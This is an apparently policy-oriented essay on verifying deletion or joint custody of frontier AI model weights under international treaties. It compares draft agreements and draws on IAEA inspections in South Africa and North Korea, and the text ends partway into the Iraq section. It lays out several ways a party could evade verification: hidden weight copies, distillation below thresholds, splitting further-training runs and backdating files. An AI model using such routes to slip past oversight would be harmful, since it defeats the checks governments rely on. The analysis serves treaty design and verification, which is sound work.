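# Verifying the deletion or joint custody of frontier AI models under an international agreement

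## What a clause on existing models would have to establish

Many proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence centre on limiting the scale of new AI systems. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere have already built systems above the limits under discussion. An agreement therefore needs a clause on existing models that settles whether their owners may keep using them, must destroy them or must lock them away, and how other governments could check. Governments have long made such checks on ships, missiles and chemical plants under disarmament treaties. Most of the difficulty with AI models arises because they are computer files.

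### Weights and thresholds

The file contains the model's weights, which are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that a neural network uses to turn an input into an output. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the network predicts its training data well. After that the numbers stay fixed, and running the model on a user's input is called inference. Anyone who has the weights, a comparatively short program and suitable chips can run the model without further help from the laboratory that made it.

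At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the top models with openly published weights at around one terabyte. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, whose staff have also drafted a treaty to halt the development of more capable AI.) A copy is identical to the original and can do everything it does. Running a copy also costs far less than training the original. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run.

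Drafters usually set the limit in training compute, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and roughly indicates a model's scale. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Limiting what a system can do would be preferable, according to the draft, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so the draft uses compute as the available proxy.

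A rule on training does not cover models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as of mid-2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

That stock would also change over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year in the estimates Barnett cites. He argues that the threshold would have to come down if developers could train dangerous models below it. Some lawfully trained models would then exceed the new threshold, and governments would have to apply the clause on existing models again.

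Inspectors can test a finished model's abilities directly. Its training compute is harder to establish after the fact, because the model file shows the number of weights but not the number of tokens the model was trained on. A party's declaration of past compute is therefore only as reliable as its training records.

### Use, deletion or sequestration

The mildest clause leaves existing models in use under limits, such as a cap on further training. It aims to freeze AI capability near its present level while people keep the benefits they already have, which also makes the agreement easier to accept domestically. The MIRI draft takes roughly this approach. This approach suits models that are not dangerous. Barnett argues that for dangerous models, governments would have to monitor inference, either by detecting prohibited work or by verifying that chips run only approved models, and extend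 that monitoring to small clusters.

Deletion means destroying every copy of a model's weights. It is meant to put the capability out of everyone's reach, including that of thieves and later governments, so that regaining it would take a new training run of the kind compute rules are meant to catch. AI companies have also considered deletion as a safeguard. An earlier version of the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to such policies, lists this among the commitments that later disappeared. Deletion has no practical meaning for models whose weights have been released or leaked, because the developer can no longer in effect decommission the systems that others build on them, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose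 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

Sequestration keeps the weights but makes them unusable without the consent of others. It is called escrow when a third party, or several parties jointly, hold the weights or the keys to them. The case for sequestration is that the agreement may end. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI foresee an end, and that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets criteria for when the whole treaty lapses. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario analysed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A government that expects to want its best model back in five years has a reason to refuse deletion but might still accept sequestration.

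*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights as they produce them during training, and the model runs only in authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. This could work for future models, but a model trained on ordinary chips has already existed in readable form on many machines, and encrypting one copy now does nothing to the others.

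Sequestration also changes what happens when a party leaves the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, a figure he takes from the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. A party that had deleted its models would have to train them again, while one whose models were locked would need only the key. How soon it could use them would then depend on who else held a share of that key.

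### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a government reports that it has carried out a deletion clause. Its counterpart may want to confirm any of four things:

- the declaration is complete, with every over-threshold model on it and every place where the weights are stored;
- a particular copy no longer exists;
- no other copy exists;
- nobody can use the model.

If a laboratory keeps a two-terabyte model on the servers of one data centre, inspectors can watch technicians overwrite and shred every drive, then truthfully report that this copy is gone. But an engineer may have sent the file to a server in another city a month earlier. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, that takes 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 10<sup>10</sup> = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The laboratory would then still have the model, and the inspectors could not discover this by examining the shredded drives.

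Stray copies of a model can exist without anyone planning to keep them because ordinary training, as Barnett explains, runs many instances of the weights on different hardware and saves numerous checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole process, someone might extract weights through the physical emissions of the chips, which would be much easier for the developer, who owns the building, than for an outsider. The weights may also have left before any monitoring began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and adds that a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince anyone of it. He advocates stopping such models before anyone trains them, and the conclusion suits that position, but his argument about copies does not depend on it.

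A declaration can be honest, or accurate about every model it lists, and still be incomplete. A party can list every copy it knows of while a thief holds another. It can also leave out a model that no outsider has heard of.

Safety requires that nobody can use the model. This can be true even if copies survive, for example if all of them are encrypted and no one can assemble the key. Lack of hardware is a weaker guarantee, because the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster has up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a one-terabyte model and some working data, or for a two-terabyte model after its holder halves the precision of its weights.

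The options differ in how much a verifier must check. If owners may keep using a model, they can hold extra copies without violating the agreement, and the verifier has to check that they respect the limits on use and further training. Deletion and sequestration both fail if one readable copy remains elsewhere, and storing the other copies in a vault sealed by two governments does not make that one easier to find.

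### What counts as the model

So far "copy" has meant an identical file. A party could easily satisfy a clause that covered only identical files without giving up much, because the same capability would remain in other forms.

| Form | How it arises | How it differs from the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | Developers save the weights at intervals during training | The numbers differ, but a late checkpoint has most of the finished model's ability |
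| Fine-tuned version | Someone trains the finished model further, often for a narrower task | The weights shift slightly; most abilities remain and some may improve |
| Compressed version | Someone rounds each weight to fewer bits | At 4 bits, two terabytes become half a terabyte, with some loss of quality |
| Distilled successor | Someone trains another model on the first one's outputs | It need not share any weights with the original and may be much smaller |

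The hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, is the obvious tool for an inventory, but it identifies only exact copies. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a list of hashes misses everything in the table except the versions the party chose to declare.

Distillation is the hardest case to draft for. A laboratory could distil its best model in the months before the agreement takes effect, then destroy the original in front of inspectors. The successor's own training might fall below the compute threshold, since most of the compute went into training the original. Drafters could close this route by counting the original's compute towards the successor's total. The clause would then cover any model whose training data included enough output from an over-threshold system, and because AI-written text is all over the internet, it is hard to say which models that would exclude. A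 narrower definition would be easier to verify but also easier to evade. I expect negotiators to settle on declared lineage, with the clause covering checkpoints and fine-tuned or compressed versions, and deliberate distillation treated as a separate offence.

Training data and code are not copies of the model, but a party that keeps them can rebuild it. Rebuilding requires a large training run, which is subject to the ordinary compute rules.

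### Warheads, chips and files

Inspectors of physical arms can rely on scarcity. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships to be scrapped, and a navy could not replace a battleship quickly or in secret. The START I treaty of 1991 capped the United States and the Soviet Union at 6,000 deployed warheads each. A party that hid 1 percent of that number would have kept 60 warheads, a serious violation but a small part of its arsenal. The proportion destroyed does not matter for model weights, because a laboratory that keeps one copy out of a thousand keeps the whole capability. If it doubles the number of copies every 27 minutes, it has a thousand again in under five hours.

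AI chips are much more like warheads than model weights are. They can carry serial numbers, a few factories make virtually all the advanced ones, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide. Research on verifying AI agreements has built on these facts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is physical. The report concludes that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

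Stored weights are mostly a side issue in this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses three goals: locating chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training run, and checking that a model under evaluation is the real one. It also proposes strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, as a way of monitoring all use of a model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 technical measures. One is security for weights, and another, rated at low readiness, is models that run only on particular hardware. Verified deletion is not on the list. The paper says that governance would need to focus on inference where dangerous systems already exist.

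*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, states that its methods cover thousands of chips running for months and largely exclude small-scale use of a frontier model. In a footnote, it suggests that security features on chips, or taps on the network between them, might show that a model's weights remain encrypted and that all its uses are known. Whistleblowers and interviews would be less reliable here, because so few people need to be involved. Another footnote raises the possibility that even a perfect set of tests could miss hidden models, because nobody would know to test them.

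Plan A continues the emphasis on chips: each side declares its compute, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long a secret programme would need to catch up during such a pause. In one calculation, the time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later, because compute keeps growing. A party that had kept a frontier model it promised to destroy would catch up at once.

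How much this gap matters depends on what a model can do on a handful of chips. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can find. Barnett is most concerned about models able to automate AI research, which could produce better algorithms through inference alone, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. Nobody has established how small such an operation could be. If 16 chips were enough, inspectors could count every large data centre in the world and still miss it.

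## The MIRI draft agreement and other treaty texts: what they ask for existing models

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, most with notes explaining the reasoning. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body of inspectors and specialists would do the daily work. Most of the articles deal with chips, training and research, so readers have to infer what they imply for existing models.

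### Three limits on training

Article II defines three amounts of training compute, and Article IV turns them into rules. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, keeps all three numbers:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP into a run of post-training, which means further training of a model after its initial training. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
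- A run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs a report in advance, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility.

These numbers fit the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that this cluster runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, or about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. It would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 10<sup>22</sup> / (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 633,000 seconds, a little over a week. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take two years, which they consider somewhat impractical for someone trying to cheat.

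They do not work out how long it would take to reach the middle limit, which is the one that applies to existing models. At the same speed, a group with 16 unmonitored chips and an old model could reach this limit on further training in 73 days. Training takes more memory than running a model, so the group would have to choose a smaller model or adjust only some of the weights. The draft also sets this limit for each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Five runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would each stay within it, although inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones if they knew about them.

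### What the articles require for stored weights

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must give the Technical Body a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

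The draft agreement has no such register for weights, and no article requires a party to declare, delete or lock up a model it already has. Several provisions come close to requiring this, and they show how far the draft's mechanisms would extend.

Under Article IV, a party that trains a new model above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP must hand over saved checkpoints and the finished model if the Technical Body requests them. The body could therefore hold a copy of a fairly small new model without knowing how many much larger old ones exist. Article XIII lets the body test only models produced by declared training or post-training under the agreement, so it does not cover an old model that nobody trains further. This is odd because the notes to the article state that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. Using those methods would not bring the model under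 the article, since prompting does not change the weights and so does not count as training.

The draft does not settle what happens to a model produced by an illegal training run. A party that discovers such a run must report it and halt it if it is still going on. In a dispute, the Executive Council can order measures such as extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware. The list of measures is open-ended, so the Council could presumably order deletion too, but the draft does not mention this.

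Inspectors could learn something about existing models through inspections under Article VII, which covers the use of chips. One method it suggests is to rerun a declared workload and compare the results. To rerun inference, inspectors would need the weights the operator used, so over time they could list the models running in monitored data centres, but they would learn nothing about models kept only in storage.

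The draft's short-notice inspections would not help much either. Under Article X, a party must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles that leave. This procedure suits chips, but not a model file, which can be sent over a network in under half an hour. The Council also decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Even if an inspection went ahead, inspectors would have no violation to look for, because keeping an old model is lawful under the draft.

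Article XV, on withdrawal, has the strictest language. A party must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while others certify that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous systems, including any above the thresholds. A state could run DeepSeek-R1 legally until its last day in the agreement and would then have to be incapable of running it. To ensure this, the article calls for removing or disabling all covered chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Its only example of such an asset is chipmaking equipment. If weights do not count, others could not honestly certify that the departing state was unable to deploy an over-threshold system, because it would keep its models and any clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are enough to run some of them.

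The closest thing to an inventory of models is in Appendix C, which sketches a possible staged route to the agreement. In the second stage, the United States and China exchange annual confidential reports on "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware but not its weights. Other countries may voluntarily report how many large models they have above agreed thresholds. These reports would come before the agreement, and its articles contain no duty to continue them. Still, the drafters apparently thought governments might accept some disclosure about models. A list with a hash for each model, which a later section works through, would go further without revealing the weights.

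### The case for leaving existing models in use

In the notes to Article IV, Scher and colleagues explain why they would allow the use of the 50 to 100 existing models above the limit. Many of the models' weights "will have been openly released", so they consider it feasible to prevent large modifications but not use. For published models, it is hard to dispute that use can't be prevented, since anyone may have downloaded the files.

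The argument does not apply to closed models, whose weights only the developer is supposed to have. A company that offers a model through a website can shut it off for everyone at once. Nobody could prove deletion, for the reasons given earlier, but a rule could still make a difference because a government could end ordinary use of the model and restrict access to its weights.

One of the better arguments for sparing closed models is political. Scher and colleagues describe the draft as a balance between efficacy and what governments would accept, and count the continued use of AI chips as an incentive to join. An agreement that shut down services people use at work every day would lose much of that appeal.

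Fairness is another reason to exempt all existing models. An agreement that destroyed closed models but spared published ones would penalise the companies that had kept their weights secure. It would also give any company that stood to lose its best model a reason to publish the weights just before the agreement took effect, which would be about the worst outcome for control. The exemption removes that incentive.

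Banning secret copies of models would also be dangerous, because nobody can check for them. Article XII of the draft permits sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, on credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement. If keeping a secret copy were also a violation, a government could accuse its rival of it at any time, and the rival could not prove its innocence. Leaving possession legal keeps such accusations from becoming grounds for force under the agreement.

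These arguments against deletion do not justify letting owners keep their models undeclared or copy them at will. A party could register a closed model and restrict who may copy it without its users noticing any change. No article in the draft stops the owner of a closed model from selling or publishing its weights, unless one stretches Article I's general ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" to cover this.

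To justify setting the draft's limit below the level of present models, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty and START I, which also set limits below what the parties already had. Both treaties required the parties to give up the excess, but the draft does not.

The cut-off date is also a problem because the exemption covers every model created before the agreement enters into force, however large. A laboratory that expected the agreement could start the largest training run it could afford, finish the day before, and keep the model. The exemption would then protect a model far beyond anything foreseen when the draft was written in 2025. An earlier cut-off, such as the day negotiations were announced, would reduce the incentive to rush, but inspectors would then have to establish when a model was trained, and a laboratory can alter the dates on its files.

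### Models that are dangerous to run

Scher and colleagues concede that their approach depends on timing. They write that if someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, or one that could substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. In their view, such controls would be more invasive than those in the draft, and monitoring could become more expensive or even impossible as models improve. They argue that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

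With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can largely rule out training by fitting slow cables. But slow cables can't prevent a model from designing a better training algorithm while still letting it answer customers, because both are inference.

The MIRI draft agreement leaves inference mostly unrestricted. Its stated reason is that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

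In September 2026, *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own safety framework, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The classification bears on the first of the two conditions, catastrophic harm through inference. It is not direct evidence on the second, which the August 2025 judgement addressed, because skill at breaking into computers is different from skill at AI research. It is also a company's own label, not a finding by an international body. But a developer has now reported that one of its finished models is dangerous enough in one field to need special controls, and under the draft it could keep running that model.

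OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, which protects against misuse by ordinary customers but not by someone who has the weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that attackers who obtain a model's components could remove its safety filters or train it further. There is therefore a reasonable case for letting customers use such a model while its owner accounts for every copy of the weights. The MIRI draft permits customer use but doesn't require the owner to account for the copies.

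Governments could fix this fairly easily once they had an agreement. The Technical Body can propose changes to definitions and methods, and under Article XIV an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on it. While the United States and China are the only members, they could add an article on existing models without waiting for anyone else to ratify it. Lowering the training thresholds, which the head of the Technical Body can do immediately for up to thirty days, would not help, because the thresholds do not affect finished training runs.

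### A ban on possession

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would commit each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. The later MIRI draft uses the same threshold, but Miotti's treaty applies it to finished models as well as to training.

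Read literally, this clause requires deletion. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second country ratifies it. From then on, both countries would have to treat any company, university or private person with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 as breaking the law. The treaty sets no transition period or method of disposal, and it does not require anyone to list the models they have. States self-report the amount and location of their advanced hardware. They also promise to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators, and an international agency to verify compliance, but the treaty does not assign anyone to check that a model has been deleted.

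The ban on transfer is another obstacle to joint custody. A laboratory that handed its weights to an international body would be transferring an over-threshold system, and the body would then possess one. Article VI assigns the future agency to research highly powerful systems, so the author may have meant to exempt it, but no clause in the treaty allows a party to give it a model, which leaves destruction as the only clear way to comply.

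The author may not have intended the word "possession" to mean as much as it does here. His summary of the article mentions only an agreement not to develop systems above the limit, and he lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the treaties he drew on. Bans on possession are normal for weapons, but that convention backs its ban with declarations and inspections. According to Scher and colleagues, states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

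One part of Miotti's treaty that is directly useful for finished models requires each state to develop and test an emergency plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by withdrawing customers' access to its interface. Withdrawing access can work within minutes for a closed model, though the weights remain on the company's servers.

The treaty also has a flawed measure of compute, because it defines FLOP as operations in 32-bit precision. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a company could argue that its model had used hardly any FLOP. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations performed, whichever is higher. Under a rule on possession, the definition could determine whether a company may keep its best model.

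### Audits and joint laboratories

Other proposals would allow large models under certain conditions. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, though a pause would leave existing weights in place.

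Audits could in principle separate dangerous existing models from harmless ones more precisely than a compute threshold does, but the tests are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A treaty that ordered the destruction of every model that passed would probably destroy some harmless ones, and its opponents would object to this.

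The most thorough tests need access to the weights, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its results, so a clause on existing models would rely on American officials to vouch for American models and Chinese officials to vouch for Chinese ones. China had no official national institute when the review appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work.

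*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and post-training but replaces the two-country council with one of 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority of the council can order a short-notice inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. That would be important if inspectors had to look for weights.

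| Text | Models already above the threshold | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Owners keep and run them; at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in any run of further training | A technical body under a US-Chinese council, and both states separately |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The same limit on further training | An international agency under a 15-member council |
| Miotti | Possession, use and transfer banned; no procedure for disposal | States report their own hardware; an agency is still to be negotiated |
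| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold; development can be paused | A network of national AI safety institutes |

The number of models covered depends heavily on the compute threshold. The campaign group PauseAI would set it at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. MIRI counted about 30 models above that level as of 2025, starting with GPT-4, compared with the 50 to 100 above 10<sup>24</sup>.

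PauseAI's threshold also includes the number of weights, as well as capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4. Several researchers, including Miotti and his co-authors, reject the number of weights as a measure because training compute is easier to monitor. That is true before a training run starts, but the number of weights is easier to check in a finished model, because it can be read from the file and the training compute cannot. A clause on existing models might therefore do better to use the number of weights, even though it would miss a small model trained for a very long time.

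Some plans would put the largest models under joint control from the start. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, reserves development above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and bans all development above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Another plan would give a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) a similar monopoly above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

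A joint laboratory could control who copies its weights from the first day of training. No government can now do that for the models companies already have. The laboratory would help much less with these existing models, because a company that contributed one could keep copies. The other members would also have to trust that the company had contributed its best model.

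## South Africa, North Korea and Iraq: checking a first declaration of weapons

If an agreement required governments to declare their existing models, inspectors would start with a list written by the government they were inspecting, covering years when no outsider had been watching. Inspectors faced this problem in three countries in the early 1990s. South Africa had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons, North Korea admitted to having a little plutonium, and Iraq said it had already destroyed many of its banned weapons.

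### Correctness, completeness and the material balance

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new member first sends the IAEA a report of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check that the report is correct, meaning that the listed items exist in the stated form and amount, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. They can establish correctness by counting and measuring, but completeness is harder to establish because they have to look for items the state has not declared.

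One way to look is to work out how much material a country should have and compare that with what it declares. Inspectors do this with a material balance. The remainder is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant enriches uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The plant holds no uranium at the start or end of the accounting period. It receives 100,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711 percent, or 711 kg, is uranium-235. It ships 400 kg of product enriched to 90 percent, containing 360 kg of uranium-235, and 99,600 kg of depleted uranium at 0.35 percent, containing 348.6 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 711 − 360 − 348.6 = 2.4 kg of uranium-235.

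If the depleted uranium really contains 0.36 percent, the MUF becomes −7.6 kg, as if the plant had created uranium. At 0.34 percent, it is 12.4 kg. A careless measurement of this waste can therefore look like the theft of 10 kg, or conceal it. MUF is a gap in the accounts, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement errors and losses in the plant can explain it.

### South Africa: the bombs were gone but the uranium remained

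By November 1989, South Africa had built six nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. On 26 February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. Armscor, the state arms company, took them apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to its producer, the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium arrived on 6 September, and the country's inspection agreement took effect on 16 September. The government then declared the uranium but not the dismantled bombs, which the treaty did not require it to disclose.

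IAEA inspectors began work in November 1991 with instructions to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the Atomic Energy Corporation first offered them the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. The inspectors considered these insufficient and obtained the accounts of both of the country's enrichment plants, details of imports, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. The inspection agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

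The inspectors checked a random selection of the records for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen. The electricity data, the hours each part of the plant had been available, and the registers of uranium going in and out agreed with one another and with the declared production. An operator can falsify one register fairly easily, but making fifteen years of different records agree is much harder. The inspectors also analysed samples of the uranium.

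The uranium-235 balance nevertheless showed a discrepancy. The plant's operators had measured their valuable product carefully, but they had no formal programme for checking their measurements of depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. The invented example above has the same weakness. In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

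That wording describes the result of a search, and the team had missed two shafts that South Africa sank in the 1970s for nuclear tests. The shafts were at Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. When the team visited in 1992, it saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp inside. Its hosts said that the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap, and no test had taken place there, but the 1992 report does not mention the shafts.

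De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before. The same IAEA inspectors investigated the programme, now with help from nuclear weapons experts. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that they interviewed the main staff and audited every transfer of highly enriched uranium to Armscor and back. They also compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with logbooks kept during construction and handwritten lists from the dismantling.

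Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first device, which was meant for a demonstration test, or how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme had used. The inspectors also re-examined the discrepancy at the pilot plant and, using thousands more operating records and technical reports on chemical losses, reduced it to a level that normal uncertainties could explain. Neither report gives the size of the discrepancy.

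In September 1993 the IAEA wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low-enriched uranium for power stations, was still unresolved. The IAEA had needed 22 months, 22 missions and more than 150 inspections of individual sites to get this far. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, all current or former IAEA safeguards officials, later wrote that inspectors had needed extensive cooperation from the South Africans to get access to closed plants and old records.

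The inspectors also had to decide when an item counted as destroyed. One test was whether rebuilding it from its remains would be slower or more expensive than starting again. They recommended keeping the archive for three more months in case questions arose and then destroying it, because documents that prove what a country built can also help someone rebuild it. An AI laboratory's training records would raise the same problem.

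### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not submit its first declaration until 4 May 1992. It reported separating about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium builds up in reactor fuel during use, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), 100 grams is too little for even a crude bomb.

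Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers had handled the purified metal. Plutonium's composition shows how long ago it was separated. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9 percent after two years and 14 percent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, samples taken in 1992 should all have indicated an age of about two years. Albright reports that they instead suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

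A second test compared the isotopes in the plutonium with those in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mixture of isotopes. North Korea's samples did not match, which implied that it had processed other fuel rods as well. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, so it should have contained more plutonium.

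North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misunderstood how irradiation varied inside the reactor. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

These tests showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) puts the possible undeclared plutonium at "grams or kilograms". North Korea would have had at most a few tens of grams more if the extra fuel had come from a small research reactor, but it could have had several kilograms if the fuel had come from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He warned that estimates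 of this kind could be too high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating.

To narrow the range, inspectors wanted to examine the waste. Satellite photographs showed two suspected waste sites that North Korea appeared to have disguised. At one of them, workers had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, so that it looked like it had only one. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and had seen no sign of a basement. North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to visit any site, but it refused when the agency asked to return and take samples, and called both sites military. It also objected to inspections based on another country's intelligence.

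On 1 April 1993, the IAEA's governing board found that North Korea was in breach of its inspection agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. The board did not claim that North Korea had hidden a bomb's worth of plutonium.

The best remaining evidence was in the Yongbyon reactor. North Korea said that nearly all the original fuel was still there. The IAEA could have tested this by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting inspectors select rods, and offered to let them take samples later from the storage pond. By then nobody would know where each rod had been, so the measurements would be meaningless. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it was too late to select the rods it needed. The fuel still existed, but inspectors could no longer use it to determine what had happened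 to the original load.

### Iraq: a claim that was mostly true and impossible to verify

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to give them up for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them and kept two-thirds of its operational missiles. In July 1991, according to Iraqi officials, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, who ran the country's military industries, ordered the destruction of weapons and related items. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) gives their explanation that keeping the weapons would have complicated and prolonged the inspections. (UNMOVIC was the second of two UN inspection bodies in Iraq; the first was the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM.)

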